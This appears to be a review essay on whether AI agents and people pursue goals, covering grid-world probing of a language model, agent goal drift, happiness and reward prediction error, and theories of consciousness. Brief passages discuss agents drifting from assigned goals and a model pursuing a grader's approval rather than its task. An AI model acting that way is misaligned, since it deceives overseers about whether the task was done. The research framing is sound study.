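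When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which shows that it could pursue a means to an end. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

About 97% of the moves were optimal, so the 75% of mistakes that went towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. We would also need to know how many mistakes would go towards the key by chance, which might be about half in an open grid. Another test gives clearer evidence that the key attracted the model. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% or so we would expect from an agent with no preference for the key.

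Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the key is rather like the lever that a rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. A simpler explanation is that the prompt defined the symbols for keys and doors, which could have suggested to the model that keys mattered. Leaving out those definitions when there is no door would help to decide between the two explanations.

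### Looking for the map and the plan inside the model

Researchers can look for beliefs and plans in an AI agent's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to identify what was in each grid square from the model's activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% for some grids. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls. The model seems to have a rough map that contains mainly what it needs for the task.

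An inaccurate map of the grid could explain some of the model's mistakes, as a poor sense of smell would for the mouse that always goes where it smells cheese. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% on average would have been right if the probe's map had been correct. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, because a grid often has more than one good move. Over all moves, 87% were optimal in the real grid and 83% in the probe's map, so the real grid was the better guide to what the model did. The probe may just be reading the model's map badly.

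Arghal and colleagues used other probes to look for plans. A probe could predict the model's first move 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was only 7%, but chance would give 0.1%. Both these longer plans and the map were harder to decode from the model's activity after the reasoning than before it. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts this activity from representing the general layout towards representing the next move.

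A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the information about the goal's position, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing the activity in one layer at the places where they had trained the probes did not change the moves. We have good evidence that the model contains information about the goal's position, but not that the patterns the probes found guide its moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

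### Small worlds and prompted goals

The block and grid experiments both give the model its goal in a prompt. They can show how well a model pursues an assigned goal, but not what it would pursue without instructions or whether it acquired other goals in training. Everitt and colleagues note this limitation of their own measure.

Agents can also drift from an assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to situations that favoured a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree, which a short task with five blocks would not reveal.

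Small worlds leave out much of what makes goals hard to pursue. A model that sees the whole grid doesn't have to explore, remember where it has been or cope with uncertainty about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids because language models did badly when they could see only part of the grid, which made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of purpose. That is sensible for a first experiment, but their results come from one model doing one kind of task.

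The more serious limitation is that different goals require the same moves in a small world. GPT-OSS-20B would fetch the key for the locked door whether it was trying to reach the square, follow the user's instructions, or satisfy a grader. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish the last two goals. Researchers could train one copy of the model to believe that graders reward collecting keys and users dislike it, train another to believe the reverse, and then see which copy picks up more useless keys.

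## Feelings, consciousness and the goals of conscious agents

An AI agent may try to get a high score from its grader whether or not it feels anything. People do feel things, and according to one old view, all they ultimately want is to feel good. If that were true, and if feeling good were just the brain's response to reward, the goals of conscious agents would reduce to reward. What makes people feel good and whether feeling good is all they pursue are separate questions.

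### Happiness after wins and losses

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose 150 times between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they used a slider to rate how happy they were at that moment. The participants won money overall but did not become happier. Their average rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, not a significant change.

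The ratings fitted this equation better than they fitted a range of alternatives:

$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} CR_j + w_2 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} EV_j + w_3 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-j} RPE_j$$

If the person chose the certain amount, CR is that amount. If she gambled, EV is the average value of the gamble and RPE is the result minus that average. γ is a forgetting factor, not a discount on future rewards. Its average was 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago has 0.61⁵, or 8%, of the effect of £1 received now.

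Suppose that each pound of expected value (EV) adds 3 points of happiness and each pound of reward prediction error (RPE) adds 6. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an EV of £1, so winning adds 3 + 6 = 9 points and losing takes away 3, because 3 − 6 = −3. If the gamble is between £2 and £1, the EV is £1.50, and winning £2 adds 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 points. The same win brings less happiness when the person expected more, provided that RPE has a larger weight than EV, as it did in the experiment.

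Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 people who could always see their total earnings, and with 21 people who saw the results of only about half their gambles. They also ran a shorter version on smartphones, in which 18,420 people gave more than 200,000 ratings. All three weights were positive every time. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, a preregistered replication from 2021, mostly confirmed the original results. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) again found a larger weight for RPE than for EV in samples of 44, 747, 235 and 116 people. In the three non-clinical samples, prediction errors affected happiness less in people with more of the symptoms specific to depression, though the correlations were weak.

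There is good evidence that happiness during a gambling game depends on expectations as well as winnings, but it is less clear that happiness simply is reward prediction error. In the experiment with hidden results, the equation with prediction error had a median r² of 0.43, while a version that used the amount won instead reached 0.39. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, also found that unequal results made people less happy on average, even when they were the ones who got more. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, happiness also rose after skilled performance that earned nothing. We could count fairness and skill as rewards, but then we would be using people's happiness to find out what their rewards are.

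### Winning the race or winning the prize

*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated two kinds of prediction error that usually occur together. The 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The prize for each car was visible and changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience how likely each car was to win.

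Suppose you think your car has a 0.8 chance of winning, and it wins. The error in your estimate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The reward prediction error is 10 − 8 = 2 points if the prize is 10, and 90 − 72 = 18 points if it is 90. Only the first error helps you bet better next time, because the next prize will be random. Happiness followed the first error much more closely than the second, both when the chances stayed the same and when they switched every 20 races.

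Blain and Rutledge conclude that how people feel depends more on learning than on reward. But the participants may simply have liked picking the winner, especially since the screen framed a winning car in green and crossed out a losing one in red. One could test this by showing people the chances of winning and making them learn the prizes. If learning matters more, their happiness should then track their errors in predicting the prizes.

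Sometimes the car less likely to win was the better bet because its prize was much larger. Participants chose it 61% of the time when the chances were stable and 76% of the time when they switched. They took the prize into account when betting, although it had little effect on how happy they felt afterwards. Someone trying to feel as happy as possible after each race would have backed the likelier winner. These choices show that people can pursue something other than momentary happiness, but because participants were told to collect points, they don't show how often people do so in ordinary life.

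### What a happiness rating can show

Participants might have rated how well the game was going, or what the experimenter seemed to expect, instead of their happiness. Rutledge and colleagues did several checks. If the ratings had been reports of earnings, they should have followed earnings closely when the total was on the screen, but the equation still explained them better than earnings did. The smartphone players were anonymous and unpaid, and even each player's first rating fitted the pattern. The slider always started in the middle, which might have held ratings down as earnings rose. But among 2,211 people who won money and whose average rating was below the middle, happiness rose only from 42 to 43.

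These checks make it likely that the ratings reflect something about how people felt, but they don't show that a rating of 60 means the same thing to two people, or that the equation applies to grief or a happy marriage.

A good fit to the equation is also not evidence that the rater has feelings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave a text version of the gambling game to four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Like people, the models reported more happiness after gains than after losses, and the equation described both sets of ratings well. The models had learned from a lot of human writing, in which people are pleased to win and sorry to lose, so they could produce such ratings without feeling anything. We trust people's ratings more because we already have good reason to think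 people have feelings.

### Whether people want to feel good

If good feeling comes from outcomes that are better than expected, it is hard to sustain. A person whose expectations are accurate will have prediction errors that average zero, however much she wins. Gershman mentions a study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events.

This design makes sense if feelings help an agent learn, but it would be odd if the agent's goal were to feel good. In the simulations of *The pursuit of happiness*, agents learned faster in many environments when their reward depended on comparisons with what they expected or could have had, although these comparisons often led to unhappiness. On this view, happiness is more like a training signal than a goal. Gershman instead takes the gambling results as evidence that people value prediction errors themselves,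 as his model of goal choice requires. But the ratings show how people felt after an error, not that they chose in order to get one.

People can also be drawn to things that make them less happy. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, uncertainty made participants more curious, but they were slightly happier about lotteries with more certain outcomes.

The best-known argument that people want more than good feeling comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If you cared only about how your life felt, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to write the novel and not just experience writing it.

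This is a human version of Turner's choice between reward and the task. The knight looking for the Holy Grail would presumably choose the task, since he does not want a delightful but false belief that he has found the Grail.

Most people do refuse in surveys, perhaps partly because they prefer whatever they already have. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes an experiment on this status quo bias, in which people were more likely to choose an investment if the experimenters presented it as the current one. To look for the bias, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in 2010. He told people that they were already in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Opinion was roughly evenly divided when he told them nothing about their real lives, but a large majority chose to stay when he told them that they were really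 in prison.

Dan Weijers later asked people whether a stranger should live in a machine or outside it. The stranger had unknowingly spent half his life each way, so neither option was the status quo. A small majority chose the machine.

These results seriously weaken the argument from the original refusals, but they don't support the view that people care only about feelings. In De Brigard's version, status quo bias favours staying in the machine, yet about half the people wanted to leave a familiar life for an unknown one. Some may have hoped for a more pleasant life outside, but it seems likely that many wanted their lives to be real.

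A defender of the old view could say that people refuse the machine because the thought of plugging in feels bad now. That may be true, but it would show only that feelings influence the choice, not that they are its goal. A woman who buys life insurance may feel relieved when she thinks of her children being safe. If relief were her goal, a pill that made her falsely believe she was insured would do just as well. Her feelings may help motivate her, but her goal is for her children to have enough money.

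### Good feeling as falling free energy

Active inference offers a different account of valence, which is how good or bad a feeling is. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define it as the rate at which free energy falls:

$$\text{valence}(t) = -\frac{dF}{dt}$$

Valence is positive when the world is increasingly matching the agent's expectations and negative when it is increasingly violating them. They distinguish particular emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down:

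| Free energy over four moments | How it is changing | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 7, 4 | Falling faster and faster | Hope |
| 10, 7, 5, 4 | Falling more and more slowly | Happiness |
| 4, 5, 7, 10 | Rising faster and faster | Fear |
| 4, 7, 9, 10 | Rising more and more slowly | Unhappiness |

Relief comes when free energy stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and starts to rise. Joffily and Coricelli propose that valence also helps an agent adjust how fast it learns. If things are getting less predictable, the world has probably changed, so the agent should learn faster from new evidence. In their simulations, an agent that did this tracked a changing probability about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the world was.

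Pleasant surprises are a difficulty, because an unexpected treat can violate expectations as much as an unexpected puff of air. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that studies of perception link successful prediction with positive feeling, whereas in gambling games people are happier after positive prediction errors. Unpleasant discoveries pose the opposite problem. When the mouse that hears a rustle works out that there may well be a cat nearby, its free energy falls, which ought to feel good.

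Joffily and Coricelli reply that an agent has expectations at several levels. If an old friend who lives far away turns up at your door, the visit violates your expectations about where your friend is but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people you love. Someone who sees a bicycle heading straight for him correctly predicts its path, but he also expects not to get hurt when he goes for a walk, just as the mouse presumably expects to be safe.

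This reply makes the theory consistent with the examples, but it could make the theory consistent with almost any feeling. Joffily and Coricelli accept that we can test the theory only after specifying the agent's model. For a real person, we would need to find out which expectations she has at which level without using her feelings as evidence. Steady pain is a further problem, because valence is zero when free energy is high but constant, so a constant toothache should feel neutral. Perhaps no real toothache is perfectly constant, but people don't seem to suffer only when the pain is getting worse.

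*What is mood?* (Clark, Watson and Friston, 2018) links valence to confidence instead. On this account, positive emotions go with precise predictions about the consequences of one's actions, while negative emotions go with uncertainty and helplessness. Depression is then a firm expectation that the world will be unpredictable. This explains a constant toothache better, since the sufferer may constantly feel unable to do anything about it. But a prisoner who knows exactly what punishment each action will bring can predict the consequences precisely, and is unlikely to feel good about them.

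Even if one of these definitions matched every human feeling, it wouldn't explain why there is any feeling at all. A weather program's free energy can fall as it learns, but we have no reason to think the program feels pleasure when this happens. Joffily and Coricelli's definition is best understood as a proposal about which feelings an agent has, given that the agent is conscious.

### Felt needs

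Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, tries to explain why there is feeling. The philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why the brain's processing comes with experience. Solms thinks it looks so hard because researchers started with vision. We can perceive and learn unconsciously, so explaining how vision works will never explain why seeing is conscious. But it seems contradictory for a feeling to be unconscious.

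An organism can often keep its temperature and water near their set points automatically, but in unfamiliar situations it has to choose what to do. Solms argues that feelings guide this choice by showing which need is most urgent and whether things are getting better or worse. In his account, growing uncertainty about a need feels bad and shrinking uncertainty feels good, while the kind of feeling, such as hunger or thirst, identifies the need. He doesn't think thermostats are conscious, and he points out that our bodies regulate blood pressure without our feeling it.

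The evidence concerns where feeling arises in the brain. Small injuries to the core of the brainstem can cause coma, while some children born almost without a cerebral cortex are awake and responsive. Solms quotes the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five families of such children. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried at appropriate moments and preferred certain toys and tunes, and some used switches to turn on a favourite toy. This is good evidence that a person can have preferences and pursue simple goals with almost no cortex. It is also some evidence of feeling, though a critic could say that the brainstem produces the smiles without any experience.

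The step from function to experience is weaker. Defining feelings as felt rules out unfelt feelings, but it doesn't explain why the process that ranks an animal's needs is felt. Solms accepts that an unconscious process could conceivably do the same job, but replies that animals could also have moved around without legs, and this doesn't show that legs aren't for walking. The reply fairly defends the claim that feelings have this function in vertebrates. But we don't understand how ranking needs produces an experience in the way we understand how legs produce walking, so it would be risky to conclude that a robot that ranked its needs in the same way would feel them.

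### Beliefs that can guide a choice

Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) are more cautious. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, they reviewed active inference models of experiments on consciousness and found that in all of them, what a person is conscious of corresponds to some of the brain's beliefs about the world, the body or itself. They propose that a belief is conscious if it can inform a choice between distinct courses of action, including what to report, whether or not it actually does. To be able to inform a choice, the belief must be precise enough and last long enough to stand apart from moment-by-moment sensation.

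They also simulated a sleeping brain listening to tones. An awake brain responds both to an odd tone and to a break in a longer pattern of tones, but in sleep the second response disappears. Making the model's higher level less certain about how the pattern would continue also removed the second response. This fits the idea that consciousness depends on beliefs that cover longer stretches of time. However, as Whyte and colleagues say, the model doesn't by itself explain why people lose consciousness in parts of sleep.

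The theory links consciousness to choosing between plans, but it doesn't imply that every goal-directed system is conscious. Whyte and colleagues allow that creatures without consciousness might also minimise free energy. They propose their condition as necessary and sufficient for consciousness only in humans and animals with similar brains. Without this limit, the theory would also count a navigation program as conscious, because such a program uses fairly stable beliefs about traffic to choose between routes.

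The main objection is that the theory is built from models of what people report. It may therefore explain which beliefs we can report and not which ones we experience. These could differ if some experiences are too brief or vague to guide any choice. For people, reports are the best evidence we have, so this objection doesn't refute the theory. But the theory starts with beings we already know to be conscious and explains only what they are conscious of.

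### Attraction, repulsion and the self

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, claim that a philosophical zombie, a being that acts exactly like a person but has no experience, is impossible. They start with a body that natural selection has shaped to be attracted to some states and repelled by others. The organism has no concepts at first. It learns to sort the world into objects by finding out what causes good and bad states, so valence comes before any neutral description of the world.

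An organism that has to act also needs to tell what it caused from what it merely observed. Bennett and colleagues call the ability to recognise one's own effects a first-order self. In their example, Bob wants rain and has noticed that Alice wears a raincoat only when it rains. Without a first-order self, he may force her to put the coat on to make it rain. Bennett and colleagues argue that there is something it is like to be any organism with a first-order self, and they think that mammals and insects have one. A second-order self also predicts how others see it, which they think is necessary for communicating and so for the reportable kind of consciousness. Human-like behaviour would then require both selves, and the first would bring experience with it.

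The argument depends on the claim that a first-order self brings experience. Bennett and colleagues support it by arguing that staying alive is good for a living thing and dying is bad, so its processing has a quality from the beginning. But "good" here means that selection favoured it, and "quality" seems to mean that the organism is attracted or repelled. Someone who believes zombies are possible would agree that a zombie is attracted to food and recognises its own movements, and would deny only that this feels like anything. A robot vacuum cleaner that distinguishes its own motion from a cat's also has something like a first-order self. Bennett and colleagues could exclude it because it isn't alive and has nothing at stake, but they would then need to explain why having something at stake produces experience.

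### Goal-directedness as evidence of consciousness

We can ask whether pursuing goals is evidence of consciousness without solving the hard problem. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One is agency, defined as learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially by responding flexibly when goals compete. They look at how a system works as well as how it behaves, because engineers can train a system to imitate conscious beings. A 2025 revision by a larger group also treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence, not as proof. The method assumes that the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. If that is false, an AI system could have every indicator without being conscious.

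Simple goal pursuit is weak evidence of consciousness at best, since even thermostats and bacteria do it. The Pong-playing DishBrain is a more interesting case because it consists of living brain cells. Milford and colleagues think that it may not have experiences, but that more advanced versions very possibly could. They consider a test that doctors use on unresponsive patients, in which a magnetic pulse disturbs the brain and a computer measures the complexity of the response. DishBrain probably has too few neurons to produce a complex response, and even if it got a score, nobody would know how to interpret it.

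The emphasis on competing goals is meant to exclude such simple cases. In 2009 the biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave the kind of shell they preferred. A fixed reflex would make them leave either kind equally readily, so something in the crab weighs the shock against the value of the shell. Many researchers regard such motivational trade-offs as evidence of pain, since pain in humans also competes with other motives. For example, we let go of a hot cup more readily when it is empty than when it is full of soup we want.

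But weighing one thing against another can be very simple. A crab could follow the rule "leave if the shock is above a certain level, and raise that level if the shell is good". Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso found in 1974 that even *E. coli* bacteria, which few people would say feel pain, make a kind of trade-off. When the bacteria met an attractive and a repellent chemical together, they moved according to whichever had the stronger effect at the concentrations present.

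How much a trade-off should raise our confidence that a system is conscious depends on how common trade-offs are in unconscious systems. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that crabs are conscious, and that 95% of conscious systems make such trade-offs. Seeing a crab make one raises the probability to only 17% if half of unconscious systems make them too, but to 68% if just 5% do. Nobody knows the true figures, because we can't check independently which systems are unconscious. The example of the bacteria suggests that simple trade-offs are fairly common in unconscious systems, so more demanding behaviour, such as learning to avoid a place where a shock occurred and giving up food to do so, would be better evidence.

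The absence of visible goal pursuit is also weak evidence that a being is unconscious. Milford and colleagues mention patients with completely locked-in syndrome, who cannot move at all. Such a patient may want to speak to her family, but someone watching her would see no goal-directed behaviour.
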